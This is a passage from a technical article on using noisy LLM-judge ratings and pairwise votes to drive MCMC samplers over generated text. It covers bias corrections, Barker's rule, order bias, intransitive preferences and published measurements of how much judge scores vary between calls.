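A chain that redraws both ratings at every comparison accepts the proposal with probability min(1, exp(β(S′ − S))), where S′ is the proposal's rating and S is the current output's. If two outputs have the same mean rating and the noise is symmetric, the difference S′ − S is symmetric around zero. Moves in both directions are then equally likely to be accepted, so outputs with equal base probabilities get equal shares of the samples. In the example with 5 against 1 or 9, the acceptance probability is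 0.57 in each direction.

Redrawing gives the erratic output 0.5, which is correct here because the intended target depends on the mean rating. A target based on the average weight would give it 0.79.

When two outputs have different mean ratings, redrawing the ratings makes their shares of the sample too similar. For example, suppose β = 1, the mean ratings are 1 and 0, and the difference between the ratings has normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. The chain then accepts moves to the better output with probability 0.943 and moves to the worse one with probability 0.462. The odds in favor of the better output are 2.04:1 instead of 2.72:1, so it gets 0.671 of the sample instead of 0.731.

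Redrawing gives the same result however the noise is divided between the two outputs. With retained ratings, the division is all that matters:

| Where the noise is | Intended share of the better output | Retained ratings | Redrawn ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally on both outputs | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.671 |
| Only on the better output | 0.731 | 0.818 | 0.671 |
| Only on the worse output | 0.731 | 0.622 | 0.671 |

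Retaining is exact in the first row because the factor exp(β²σ²/2) is the same for both outputs and cancels. This holds for noise of any shape, as long as it has the same distribution for every output and the average of exp(βS) is finite. A user who knows that the judge's noise meets these conditions can therefore exponentiate single ratings and retain them.

Redrawing also loses its advantage for tied outputs if the noise is lopsided. Suppose the judge always rates one output 8, and rates another 9 on six calls out of seven and 2 on the seventh, so that both average 8. With β = 0.5, the redrawn chain gives the second output 0.57 of the sample, because the occasional 2 lowers its mean from 9 to 8 but affects only one comparison in seven.

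### The penalty method

In *The Penalty Method for Random Walks with Uncertain Energies*, Ceperley and Dewing found an exact correction for normal noise in redrawn scores. They wanted to simulate atoms whose energy they could only estimate. The energy enters the target distribution through an exponential, as a rating does here.

Let D be the logarithm of the estimated weight ratio, which is β times the proposal's average rating minus the current output's. Let v be the variance of D over repeated ratings. With K independent ratings of each output, v = β²(σ²(x) + σ²(x′))/K. The program accepts the proposal with probability

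$$\min\{1,\ e^{D - v/2}\}.$$

To see why this works, let m be the true average of D and write Φ for the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Averaging the rule over the noise gives an acceptance probability of

$$A(m) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt v} - \frac{\sqrt v}{2}\right) + e^{m}\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{m}{\sqrt v} - \frac{\sqrt v}{2}\right).$$

The reverse move has the same v but an average of −m. Substituting −m for m swaps the two Φ terms, and multiplying the result by e^m gives back A(m). The ratio of the two acceptance probabilities is therefore exactly e^m, as detailed balance requires. In the example with means of 1 and 0, the acceptance probabilities become 0.873 and 0.321, and the better output gets its intended probability of 0.731.

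The correction lowers the acceptance rate, and at high noise levels the rate falls roughly like exp(−v/8). Even so, Ceperley and Dewing found that many quick, noisy comparisons usually work better than a few precise ones. In their test, a particle moved between two wells separated by a barrier, and the best standard deviation for D was typically between 1 and 3. At a standard deviation of 2, the uncorrected rule visibly smoothed out the distribution, while the penalty method recovered the exact one within statistical error. They also searched numerically for the rule with the highest possible acceptance rate and found one only slightly better than theirs.

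The proof assumes normal noise, but the penalty method can stay close to the target under some other kinds of noise. With β = 0.5 again, the output that the judge always rates 7 should make up 0.731 of the sample when paired with the one that it rates 1 or 9. The noise in the second output's rating is symmetric but far from normal, since it takes only two values. Plain redrawing gives the steady output 0.566 of the sample, and the penalty method, with v = 4, gives it 0.737.

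Long-tailed noise is a more serious problem, because the correction depends on the average of an exponential, and that average may be infinite. Ceperley and Dewing suggest bounding the error, which a fixed rating scale does automatically.

A program that retains its scores can make a similar correction by storing

$$W = \exp\!\left(\beta \bar S - \frac{\beta^2\sigma^2(x)}{2K}\right),$$

where S̄ is the average of the K ratings. With normal noise this is an unbiased estimate of exp(βr(x)). Both versions require the variance of the ratings for each output, which users rarely know. If it were known to be the same everywhere, the retained chain wouldn't need the correction in the first place.

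### When the variance is also an estimate

The program can estimate σ² from the same K ratings, using their sample variance s². But replacing σ² with s² in the correction creates another bias, because the program then exponentiates the noise in s² as well.

Ceperley and Dewing deal with this by enlarging the penalty. If the program has n independent estimates of the log ratio, and the estimated variance of their average is χ², the penalty becomes

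$$\frac{\chi^2}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\chi^2}{2(n+1)} + \frac{2\chi^4}{3(n+1)(n+3)} + \cdots\right).$$

With n = 16 and χ² = 1, it rises from 0.5 to 0.516. The result is approximate, and they recommend keeping χ² below a tenth of n.

For retained scores, Lu, Lee and Nicholls (2026), in *Bessel-Debiased Pseudo-Marginal MCMC for Generalised Bayesian Inference*, give a correction that is exact if the individual ratings are independent and normal with an unknown variance. In the notation used here, the program stores

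$$W = e^{\beta \bar S}\;\Gamma(\nu+1)\left(\frac{2}{z}\right)^{\!\nu} J_\nu(z), \qquad \nu = \frac{K-3}{2}, \quad z = \beta s\sqrt{\frac{K-1}{K}},$$

where Γ is the gamma function and J_ν is a Bessel function, one of a family of oscillating functions. With four ratings, everything after the exponential simplifies to sin(z)/z, where z is about 0.87βs.

The correction is a power series in s², with coefficients chosen so that its average over the noise is exp(−β²σ²/(2K)), the inverse of the inflation. For normal ratings, S̄ and s² are independent, so the average of W is the product of the two averages, which is exp(βr(x)).

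However, the correction can be negative. With four ratings, this first happens when βs exceeds about 3.6. The chance of a negative correction is roughly one in 70 million if βσ is 1, but 22 percent if βσ is 3. Lu and colleagues then handle the signs as Lin and colleagues did, which gives correct averages but not outputs that follow the target. Someone who needs a sample of texts should use enough ratings, or a small enough β, that negative weights practically never occur.

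Whole-number ratings are not normally distributed, so the Bessel correction removes only part of their bias. With β = 0.5, exponentiating the average of four ratings gives the output rated 1 or 9 a share of 0.618 against the output always rated 5. The correction lowers that share to 0.519, and no weight is negative here. More generally, Lu and colleagues prove that under regularity conditions the total variation error shrinks like 1/M² instead of 1/M, where M is the number of evaluations behind each estimate. This assumes that the number of groups stays fixed while the number of evaluations averaged within each group grows.

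Ceperley and Dewing had already derived the same Bessel function for their redrawn chain. Lu and colleagues point out that it isn't exact for that chain, even if the noise is normal.

### Why there is no general correction

The methods so far make assumptions about the shape of the noise. Jacob and Thiery (2013), in *On nonnegative unbiased estimators*, prove that without such assumptions, if ratings can be any real number, no single algorithm can turn every stream of unbiased ratings into a non-negative number that averages exp(βr(x)), however often it calls the judge. The same is true for every other non-constant function of the mean.

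The argument compares two nearly identical judges. Suppose the first judge's ratings of an output average 5. The second judge is the same except that one call in a million returns about minus a million, which lowers its average to 4. An algorithm that stops after a few dozen calls will almost never draw the extreme rating, so it will nearly always return the same weight for both judges. To bring the average weight down from exp(5β) to exp(4β), it would have to return an enormous negative number when the extreme rating turns up. But it isn't allowed to return negative numbers, and zero isn't low enough. The same argument rules out any algorithm if the extreme rating is made rare and extreme enough.

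A known lower limit on the ratings rules out this construction. Rare extreme ratings can then only raise the mean, and an algorithm can return a very large weight when they occur. Jacob and Thiery show that with only a lower limit, a non-negative unbiased estimate is possible only for increasing functions of the mean, such as exp(βr). With only an upper limit, the function must be decreasing, so someone who gives higher weights to lower ratings needs an upper limit.

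Scores from a judge with a 1 to 10 scale have both a lower and an upper limit. If a trained reward model can return any real number, its user would have to clip the scores. Clipping restores the guarantee, but the mean of the clipped scores then replaces r(x) in the target.

### The Poisson estimator

For ratings that never fall below a number a, there is an exact method that works for noise of any shape. The program chooses a positive number λ and draws a random whole number N from the Poisson distribution with mean λ. It then has the judge rate the output N times, independently, and computes

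$$W = e^{\lambda + \beta a}\,\prod_{k=1}^{N} \frac{\beta\,(S_k - a)}{\lambda}.$$

If N is zero, the program doesn't call the judge and the product is 1. Every factor is nonnegative, so W is too.

Since the ratings are independent, the average of the product is the product of the averages. For a given N, the average of W is therefore exp(λ + βa) times (β(r(x) − a)/λ)ᴺ. Averaging over the Poisson probabilities of N gives

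$$\sum_{n=0}^{\infty} \frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^n}{n!}\; e^{\lambda+\beta a}\left(\frac{\beta(r(x)-a)}{\lambda}\right)^{\!n} = e^{\beta a}\sum_{n=0}^{\infty}\frac{\big(\beta(r(x)-a)\big)^n}{n!} = e^{\beta r(x)}.$$

The method works because each term of the exponential series is a power of the mean rating, and multiplying separate ratings together gives an unbiased estimate of that power.

In the example where the steady output is always rated 5 and the erratic one is rated 1 or 9, let β = 0.5, a = 1 and λ = 2. Each rating of 5 contributes a factor of 0.5 × 4/2 = 1, so the steady output's weight is exp(2.5) for every N. For the erratic output, a 1 contributes a factor of 0 and a 9 contributes a factor of 2, so its weight is exp(2.5) × 2ᴺ if all N ratings are 9 and zero otherwise. All N ratings are 9 with probability 1/2ᴺ, so the average weight is also exp(2.5) for every N. The two outputs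 therefore get equal shares, as they should, and each proposal needs two judge calls on average.

The value of λ affects the noise but not the target. Quiroz, Tran and colleagues (2016) prove a result in *The block-Poisson estimator for optimally tuned exact subsampling MCMC* which, translated to ratings, means that for a given λ the variance is smallest when λ = β(r(x) − a), which is 2 in the example. But with λ = 2 the erratic output's weight has no upper limit, because 2ᴺ can be arbitrarily large. A chain that retains such weights will occasionally get stuck for a very long time, and it can't converge geometrically.

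If the ratings also have an upper limit b, setting λ = β(b − a) avoids this. Each factor becomes (S − a)/(b − a), which lies between 0 and 1, so W never exceeds exp(βb). No rating in the example is above 9, so λ would be 4. The relative variance of the erratic output's weight is the same as with λ = 2, but the steady output's weight is now noisy too. The largest weight is exp(4.5) and Z is exp(2.5), so Wang's convergence rate from the discussion of retained scores applies with R = exp(2) ≈ 7.4. The worst-case error falls below one percent after 32 steps.

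This choice of λ also gives a simple form of rejection sampling. For each candidate, the program draws N and runs N tests. In each test, the judge rates the candidate once, and the candidate passes with probability (S − a)/(b − a). The program keeps the candidate if it passes every test, and can stop at the first failure. The chance of keeping it is exp(−β(b − r(x))), which is proportional to the intended weight, so the kept outputs follow the target exactly.

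The number of calls grows with β and with the width of the scale. On a scale from 1 to 10, the average number of ratings per proposal, λ = β(b − a), is 4.5 if β is 0.5 and 18 if β is 2. A judge's fixed scale gives a strict lower limit on its ratings without extra computation. Quiroz and colleagues have a harder problem because they estimate the fit of a statistical model from small random batches of data. Finding a strict lower limit would usually require going through the whole dataset, and a very low limit would require many factors. They therefore use a limit that some estimates fall below, and handle the resulting negative weights with signs.

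The estimator depends on the ratings being independent. If a cache returned the same rating S for all N calls, averaging W over N would give exp(βS), and averaging that over ratings would give E[exp(βS)] again, putting the erratic output back at 0.79.

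## Letting a fresh judge vote decide each move

Noisy ratings need correction because the program exponentiates them, divides one by another or caps the result. If the judge instead picks the better of two outputs, the program has nothing to calculate. It shows the judge the current output and the proposal, moves to whichever one the judge picks, and stores no score. If the votes have the right odds, this loop samples the target exactly, even though every comparison has fresh noise.

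### Barker's rule and the Bradley-Terry model

In a 1965 paper on simulating a plasma, A. A. Barker used an acceptance rule that differs from the Metropolis-Hastings one. For proposals drawn from the base model, it accepts x' with probability

$$\alpha_B(x, x') = \frac{w(x')}{w(x) + w(x')}.$$

The Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, uses the same formula as Barker's rule for the probability that x' beats x. So if a judge's votes follow this model with weights w, the judge picks the proposal with the same probability that Barker's rule would accept it.

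To check detailed balance, take the probability of being at x under the target, proposing x' and moving there:

$$\frac{p(x)\,w(x)}{Z}\; p(x')\; \frac{w(x')}{w(x)+w(x')}.$$

Swapping x and x' changes nothing, so the target is stationary.

For symmetric proposals, where q(x' | x) = q(x | x'), the corresponding expression is

$$w(x)\; q(x' \mid x)\; \frac{w(x')}{w(x)+w(x')},$$

which is also unchanged by the swap. But p(x) doesn't appear in it, so the outputs now follow w(x) alone. The same judge therefore gives two different distributions depending on where the proposals come from. With random symmetric edits, nothing keeps the text close to what the base model would write, unless the judge's votes do.

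Redrawing noisy scores biases Metropolis-Hastings because the capped ratio of scores, averaged over the noise, isn't the acceptance probability that detailed balance requires. When a fresh vote decides each move, the probability of a vote to accept is the acceptance probability, and nothing else about the votes affects how the chain moves.

In the running example, a Bradley-Terry judge picks A over B two thirds of the time. The chain moves from A to B with probability 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6 and from B to A with probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, so A's share is 2/3, as intended.

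Barker's rule accepts fewer proposals than Metropolis-Hastings with exact weights. If two outputs have equal weights, it accepts half the time instead of always. Gonçalves, Łatuszyński and Roberts (2017), in *Barker's algorithm for Bayesian inference with intractable likelihoods*, note that its acceptance probability is always at least half the Metropolis-Hastings one. They also quote a bound on the long-run variance of averages:

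$$\sigma_B^2 \le 2\sigma_{MH}^2 + \sigma_\pi^2,$$

where the last term is the variance with independent draws from the target. In the running example, three votes are worth one independent draw for estimating A's share. Metropolis-Hastings needs 1.67 steps with exact weights and two with retained scores. A retained-score step also takes one judge call, so storing scores is somewhat more efficient here.

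Asking for several votes changes the target. If the program moves only when k independent votes all favour the proposal, the ratio of the two acceptance probabilities is (w(x')/w(x))ᵏ, so the chain samples p(x)w(x)ᵏ exactly. A majority of three votes turns odds of 2:1 into 2.86:1 and odds of 4:1 into 8.62:1. Suppose three outputs have weights 1, 2 and 4. The majority odds between neighbours are 2.86:1, which would imply 8.16:1 between the first and the last, but the majority vote gives 8.62:1. No set of weights fits all three pairs, so the majority vote no longer follows Barker's rule.

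### Barker's rule from separate yes-or-no votes

Some judges can only approve or reject one output at a time. Let the weight a(x) be the probability that the judge approves output x. The two-coin algorithm that Gonçalves and colleagues describe carries out Barker's rule without needing the values of a(x). For a proposal drawn from the base model, it works as follows.

1. Toss a fair coin to choose either x or x'.
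2. Ask the judge for a fresh yes or no on the chosen output.
3. If the answer is yes, make that output the chain's next state. If it is no, go back to step 1.

In each round, the algorithm chooses x' with probability a(x')/2 and x with probability a(x)/2. Otherwise it starts a new, independent round. It therefore eventually chooses x' with probability a(x')/(a(x) + a(x')).

Suppose the judge approves A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.4. The program accepts a move from B to A with probability 0.8/1.2 = 2/3. Each round settles the decision with probability 0.6, so a decision takes 1/0.6, or about 1.67, votes on average.

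No similar procedure works for the Metropolis-Hastings rule in general. That rule accepts some proposals with certainty, so an algorithm that implements it would have to accept them after every possible sequence of votes. If all the yes-probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1, any finite sequence of votes can also occur when the proposal is worse, so the algorithm would always accept worse proposals too. Barker's rule avoids this problem because it never accepts with certainty when both weights are positive.

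The program accounts for known correction factors by flipping a biased coin in step 1. For Faria and Smith's partial rewrites, it chooses the proposal with probability L/(L + L'), where L is the length of the current output and L' is the length of the proposal. If the proposal is twice as long as the current output, the program chooses it in this step a third of the time.

The method also works with any unbiased weight estimate W that stays between 0 and a known limit c, because the program can count it as a yes with probability W/c. Gonçalves and colleagues tested a version of this on a known distribution over whole numbers, with mean 20 and variance 24. The program could estimate each probability only from random draws. Over two million steps, the chain gave a mean of 20.012 and a variance of 23.989, and each decision took 4.7 rounds on average.

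Because the chain stores no scores, one lucky score can't keep it stuck on the same text. *Scalable Bernoulli Factory MCMC for Intractable Marginalised Posteriors* (2025) describes this as an advantage over methods that add extra variables to the chain, since the two-coin algorithm mixes exactly as Barker's rule with known weights would. But noisy scores still increase the number of judge calls each decision needs. With the earlier judge that scores A as 200 once in a hundred calls and otherwise as 0, and with c = 200, comparing A with B takes 133 calls on average. A round trip from A to B and back takes nine steps, compared with 600 when scores are retained, but it still takes 600 judge calls, even if the program skips the comparison when the proposal is the same text.

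So the two-coin algorithm saves proposals but not necessarily judge calls. For yes-or-no judges, the obvious alternative is a chain that takes one vote on each proposal and moves if the vote is yes. It has the same target. If the judge approves a fifth of the texts under comparison, this chain needs an average of five proposals and five votes per move. The two-coin algorithm needs two proposals and ten votes, a worthwhile trade if generating a text takes much more computation than judging it. If the two yes-probabilities sum to more than one, the single-vote chain accepts more often and needs fewer votes. For fresh drafts from the base model, rejection sampling is better than either chain because it returns independent outputs.

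### Keeping whichever output scores higher

A program can also turn two scores into a vote by keeping the output with the higher score. Many optimisation loops work this way. Whether such a loop is a sampler depends on the noise and on whether the program draws a new score for the current output.

Suppose the judge returns r(x) + G/β, with G drawn afresh from the standard Gumbel distribution for both outputs at every comparison. By the Gumbel identity for best-of-N, applied to a pool of two, the proposal wins with probability

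$$\frac{e^{\beta r(x')}}{e^{\beta r(x)} + e^{\beta r(x')}}.$$

This is Barker's rule with w(x) = exp(βr(x)), so redrawing both scores here preserves the target distribution exactly. The difference between two Gumbel variables follows a logistic distribution. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) assumes such a logistic distribution to derive the Bradley-Terry model from noisy reward scores.

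Language models already choose tokens in an equivalent way. Sampling at temperature 1 gives the same distribution as adding Gumbel noise to every token's logit, the model's raw score for that token, and taking the largest. If a judge answers with a single token, "A" or "B", and each token's logit equals r for the text it labels, the vote follows Barker's rule with β = 1. A temperature of 0.5 doubles the difference between the logits and so squares the weights. But the logits need not have this form, because the model reads both texts before it answers, so each logit can depend on both.

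Now suppose the program keeps the current output's score. A proposal must beat the stored score, which can only rise, so the loop is a hill climber. With fresh drafts and no ties, the output it holds after n drafts is the best-of-n winner, and the next draft replaces it with probability 1/(n + 1), whatever the shape of the noise. Over 1,000 drafts, the loop averages about 6.5 replacements. With Gumbel noise, the output held at the end of a long run is a nearly exact draw from the target. However, each run gives only one such draw, and the outputs along the way don't follow the target.

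If scores run from 1 to 10, the loop stays for good on the first output that scores 10, which may well be a mediocre output with a lucky score. If the program accepts ties, the loop can still move, but only to a proposal that also scores 10 when it is judged.

The rule for settling ties can matter even with fresh scores. In the running example, A and B tie whenever A scores 1. If a coin toss settles ties, A wins three quarters of comparisons and gets 75 percent of the sample, more than its target share of 67 percent. If the current output wins ties, the chain never leaves A, because B's score is never higher than A's.

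### Experiments with model choices as acceptance steps

Treating choices as Barker steps comes from cognitive science. In 2007, Adam Sanborn and Thomas Griffiths showed people pairs of stimuli, let each choice decide the chain's next state, and took the resulting sample to show what people had in mind for a category. In *Recovering Mental Representations from Large Language Models with Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024) replaced the people with GPT-4.

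They gave the model two colours, written as hue, saturation and lightness values, and asked which better matched an object such as a strawberry or a lemon. Nine tenths of the proposals were small random changes to the current colour, and the rest came uniformly from the whole colour space. They randomised the order of the two options and set the temperature to 1. For each of six objects, they ran four chains of 500 steps and compared the resulting colours with those people had chosen in an earlier study.

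The measure was the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. The vote-driven chain came closest to the human colours for four of the six objects. For chocolate its distance was 0.85, against 0.99 when GPT-4 named a colour directly and 0.96 when it answered yes or no to random colours. All the distances are large, partly because 500 samples can't fill a grid of 1,800 colour cells. The comparison measures how closely GPT-4's colours match the human ones. Zhu and colleagues list as an assumption that GPT-4's votes had the odds Barker's rule requires, and the comparison doesn't test this.

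*Structured Inference with Large Language Gibbs* (Choi, Gouk and Whitammer, 2026) applies the idea to sets of related variables, such as a cat's age, breed and coat. Its Barker Gibbs method updates one variable at a time. It draws a new value uniformly, then prompts the model to choose the more plausible of the old and new values, given the other variables.

Their other method, Gambling Gibbs, has the program supply the randomness instead of the model. The program draws a stake V uniformly between 0 and 100 dollars and offers the model a bet that costs V and pays 100 dollars if the new value is more plausible than the old one. A model that assigns probability P to winning should take the bet when V is below 100P, which happens with probability P. If P equals Barker's acceptance probability, a deterministic judge produces an exact sampler.

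In one test, the methods had to reproduce simple distributions, including the uniform distribution on 0 to 99 and the standard normal. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Gambling Gibbs missed the target and seemed to accept or reject at random. A 32-billion-parameter OLMo model that reasoned in writing came closer to the normal distribution.

The wording of the bet may explain part of the trouble. Whether one number is more plausible than another under a known normal distribution is a matter of fact, so a capable model should be certain of the answer and bet accordingly. The chain would then accept every move to a more plausible value and reject every move to a less plausible one. One printed example fits this reading. The options were 0.55 and −1.97, with a stake of $88.92 on the first. Barker's probability for 0.55 is 0.857, so the model should have declined the bet, but it accepted. In a separate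 experiment on tabular data, Choi and colleagues instead told the model that one option was real and the other fake. This question is better because, if the fake value comes from a uniform distribution, the probability that the first option is real is exactly Barker's ratio.

The large accuracy gains in the same paper come from a method that redraws each answer directly from the model's token probabilities, not from votes. That method raised the base version of Llama-3.1-8B from 79.2 percent accuracy with single-pass answers to 88.8 percent at judging whether solutions to school mathematics problems are correct.

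The biggest experiment of this kind uses images. In *Probing Perceptual Priors of MLLMs via Gibbs Sampling with Interpretable Generative Controls* (2026), Cherep, Maes and Singh studied what vision-language models take a "trustworthy" face or a "cheap" picture to look like. They built an image generator with ten sliders for each of four domains: faces, aesthetics, authenticity and the possible uses of objects. At each step, the program moves one slider to a uniformly random position, generates the new image and asks the model whether it fits the description better than the current one.

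Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-VL 235B each judged 23 descriptions, with ten chains of 2,000 steps per description, which gave each slider 200 updates per chain. The researchers report that the samples showed familiar biases as well as associations that direct questions did not bring out.

Cherep and colleagues argue that the Bradley-Terry assumption is easier to satisfy in their design because it needs to hold only for pairs of images that differ in one slider. This removes many comparisons, but the rest must still be consistent. Suppose the program raises slider 1, raises slider 2, lowers slider 1 and lowers slider 2, which returns it to the original image. Under the assumption, the log-odds of the four votes must add up to zero. If the effect of slider 1 on the votes depends on slider 2 in a way that no single score per image can explain, the sum won't be zero, and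 the sample will not follow any weights that reproduce the votes.

### Order bias and random answers

Models often favour one position, so Cherep and colleagues showed the two images in random order. Zhu and colleagues also randomised the positions of the two colours. Randomising treats both outputs equally, but it doesn't restore the correct odds.

Let d be the true log-odds in favour of x', and suppose that being listed first adds b to an option's log-odds. Write σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) for the logistic function. With random order, x' wins with probability

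$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma(d+b) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma(d-b).$$

If d and b are both 1, this is (0.881 + 0.5)/2 = 0.690. The odds fall from 2.72:1 to 2.23:1, so the chain samples a flatter distribution than the judge's underlying preferences imply. The votes also no longer fit the Bradley-Terry model, under which two steps at 2.23:1 would multiply to 4.97:1, because true log-odds of 2 produce odds of 5.32:1.

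Listing the current output and the proposal in a fixed order also distorts the chain's odds. They become 4.19:1 if the program always lists the current output first and 1.76:1 if it always lists the proposal first.

There is an exact remedy if the bias has this additive form. The program asks for one vote in each order and moves only if both favour x'. The ratio of acceptance probabilities in the two directions is then

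$$\frac{\sigma(d+b)\,\sigma(d-b)}{\sigma(-d-b)\,\sigma(-d+b)} = e^{d+b}\,e^{d-b} = e^{2d}.$$

The bias cancels, but the weights are squared, as they are whenever two votes must agree. If the judge answers with a single token, a temperature of 2 halves its log-odds and brings the ratio back to eᵈ. A program that can read the token probabilities can instead average the log-odds over the two orders and sample the vote from that average.

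When good drafts are rare, a judge that occasionally answers at random can sharply reduce their share of the sample. Suppose the judge picks at random on a tenth of its calls. A terrible output then beats an excellent one 5 percent of the time, so the odds in favor of the better output can never exceed 19 to 1. Suppose also that one draft in a thousand is good, and that each good draft has 10,000 times the weight of a poor one. Good drafts should make up 91 percent of the sample, but with the random picks they make up less than 2 percent, because the program offers so many poor drafts that one soon replaces each good one. Barker's rule would require the judge to prefer a poor draft to a good one only about once in 10,000 comparisons, and few judges are likely to be that reliable. The same fault has little effect on the running example, where A's share falls only from 0.667 to 0.65.

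A Bradley-Terry model can fit a large set of choices well even if individual votes don't have the odds it predicts. Jee and Shaw (2026), in *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*, fitted the Bradley-Terry model to 20,000 film choices from each of eight language models. When GPT-5.4 had to choose between a critically acclaimed film and a commercial success, it picked the acclaimed one 87.8 percent of the time. That percentage is taken across many pairs of films, at temperature 0. If the answer for each pair and order never changes, a film's probability of winning a vote with random order can only be 0, 1, or 1/2, with 1/2 occurring when the answer depends on the order. A chain that used these votes would mostly move to higher-ranked films, whatever odds the fitted model gave.

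### When no set of weights fits the votes

With two outputs, the Bradley-Terry model can fit any vote probability strictly between 0 and 1 by setting the ratio of their weights. With three or more, it also requires the log-odds of C over A to equal the log-odds of C over B plus the log-odds of B over A. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) gives an equivalent condition, which is that the votes must look as if winners and losers were drawn independently from two distributions. An output's weight is then its probability under the winner distribution divided by its probability under the loser distribution.

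Normally distributed noise breaks this condition. Keeping the higher of two scores then gives the Thurstone–Mosteller model, also called the probit model, which *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) describes as another common way to turn paired comparisons into ratings. Suppose three outputs have average scores of 0, 1 and 2, and the noise in the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of 1. The middle output beats the worst with odds of 5.3:1, and the best beats the middle with the same odds. If these odds were ratios of fixed weights, the best would beat the worst with odds of 5.3 × 5.3, or about 28:1, but the actual odds are 43:1.

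If the base model produces all three equally often, the chain gives them 2.3, 15.1 and 82.6 percent of the sample, so the best appears 35 times as often as the worst. Without the middle output, the ratio would be 43. The relative frequency of two outputs therefore depends on which other outputs exist. A user with a stored set of such comparisons can also estimate the distribution afterwards. Mikkola, Acerbi and Klami (2026) do this in *Score-Based Density Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, where they work with general noise distributions and correct for their effect.

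Probit votes at least fit a single ranking, but real models' votes often don't. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, had seven open-weight models compare every pair among 50 items in each of four tasks: which joke is funnier, which city is larger, which isotope has the longer half-life, and which person a runaway car should hit. They repeated each comparison in both orders and with four wordings of the question.

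They tested a condition called strong stochastic transitivity rather than just counting cycles, which can arise by chance when a model is nearly indifferent. If A beats B and B beats C, each at least half the time, then A should beat C at a rate at least as high as the higher of those two rates. Bradley-Terry and probit votes satisfy this condition, as does any judge that adds independent noise with the same distribution to one fixed score per item. In nearly every combination of model and task, the models violated it by more than sampling error could explain. The violations remained significant when the researchers looked at a single wording and order at a time, so position bias and changes of wording can't fully explain them.

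In one case, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. Chawla and colleagues suggest that each vote comes from one of several consistent rankings. They estimate that one ranking was enough for Gemma 3 12B on three of the four tasks, while DeepSeek-R1 14B needed the equivalent of almost five for the car dilemmas. Such a mixture would be a problem for a sampler even if every ranking followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, because averages of logistic functions are generally not logistic. Random order causes the same problem by mixing two sets of odds.

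The chain still has a stationary distribution when preferences form a cycle. Suppose A beats B with probability 0.8, B beats C with probability 0.8, and C beats A with probability 0.6. With equal base probabilities, the chain gives A, B and C 43, 30 and 27 percent of the sample. But detailed balance fails, because in the long run the chain moves directly from A to C more than twice as often as from C to A. It makes up the difference by returning from C to A through B. The percentages therefore depend on the acceptance rule as much as on the judge.

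*Markov Chain from Human Feedback* accepts this and defines the desired distribution by a chain in the first place. It starts from a number U(x, y) that measures how strongly people prefer y to x, and draws the next output y with probability

$$P(x, y) = \frac{p(y)\,e^{U(x,y)}}{\sum_{z} p(z)\,e^{U(x,z)}}.$$

There is no separate rejection step, though the chain can draw the same output again. If U(x, y) is r(y) − r(x), the current output cancels from the formula, and a single step from any starting output gives an exact draw from p(y) exp(r(y)). Barker's rule has the same target but takes many steps to reach it. The paper proves that the chain also converges geometrically when preferences are intransitive, at a rate that depends on how far U is from a sum of one term for x and one for y.

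When preferences form a cycle, the two methods give different results. If U is the log-odds of each vote in the example above, the new chain gives A 41 percent, B 30 percent and C 29 percent. Neither result is more accurate, because there are no underlying weights to approximate. The new chain is also harder to run with a noisy judge. A Barker step needs only one vote, but the new chain needs exp(U), and exponentiating a noisy estimate of U brings back the bias toward erratic ratings.

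## How real LLM judges vary: repeated scores, temperature zero and caches

Retaining a score works only if every proposal gets a fresh random draw and an output's scores average to its intended weight. Redrawing scores does the least harm when the noise is similar for all outputs. Researchers have measured how much LLM judges vary, mostly to find out whether benchmarks can rely on them, and the results are much more informative about some of these conditions than others.

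### Scoring the same output again

*The Coin Flip Judge?* used pairs of strong answers to 29 questions. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) had models check summaries for errors and compare chatbot conversations. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) ran a pre-registered audit on 977 Brazilian exam essays and 1,400 English ones. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026) had a judge rate 30 responses for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) used 300 short answers from a small GPT-2 model. *ListQA* (2026) rescored 9,045 answers from each of three models.

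| Study | Judges | Scores per output | Temperature | Variation between calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Coin Flip Judge?* | GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini | 50 | 1 | Standard deviation about 0.6 on a 10-point scale |
| Haldar and Hockenmaier | Llama 3.1 70B, a DeepSeek-R1 distillation, Qwen3-32B | 3 | 0.6 | Self-agreement of 0.33, 0.63 and 0.79 on summaries |
| Sunkavalli | 12 hosted models | 3 | 0.7 | Standard deviation about 43 on a 1,000-point scale |
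| Bohacek and colleagues | Not named for this test | 5 | 0, 0.5 and 1 | Mean standard deviation 0.07, 0.59 and 1.01 on a scale from −10 to 10 |
| Tiwari | LLaMA-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B | 3 | Not stated | All scores identical for 97.3 and 92.3 percent of answers |
| *ListQA* | GPT-OSS-120B | 5 | 0.7 | All scores identical for 86 to 90 percent of answers |

Self-agreement here means Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On the chatbot comparisons it was lower, between 0.27 and 0.56. Even the most consistent judge, Qwen3-32B, gave the same verdict all three times in only 61 percent of cases.

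On a common 10-point scale, the standard deviation of repeated scores is about 0.6 in *The Coin Flip Judge?* and 0.4 in Sunkavalli's audit of the Brazilian essays. Repetition's share of the total variance differs much more, at 44.7 and 7.8 percent, mainly because nearly all the answers in the first study were good, with average ratings above 9, while the essays ranged from weak to excellent. A sampler often compares drafts of similar quality, so noise may make up a large share of the differences between their scores.

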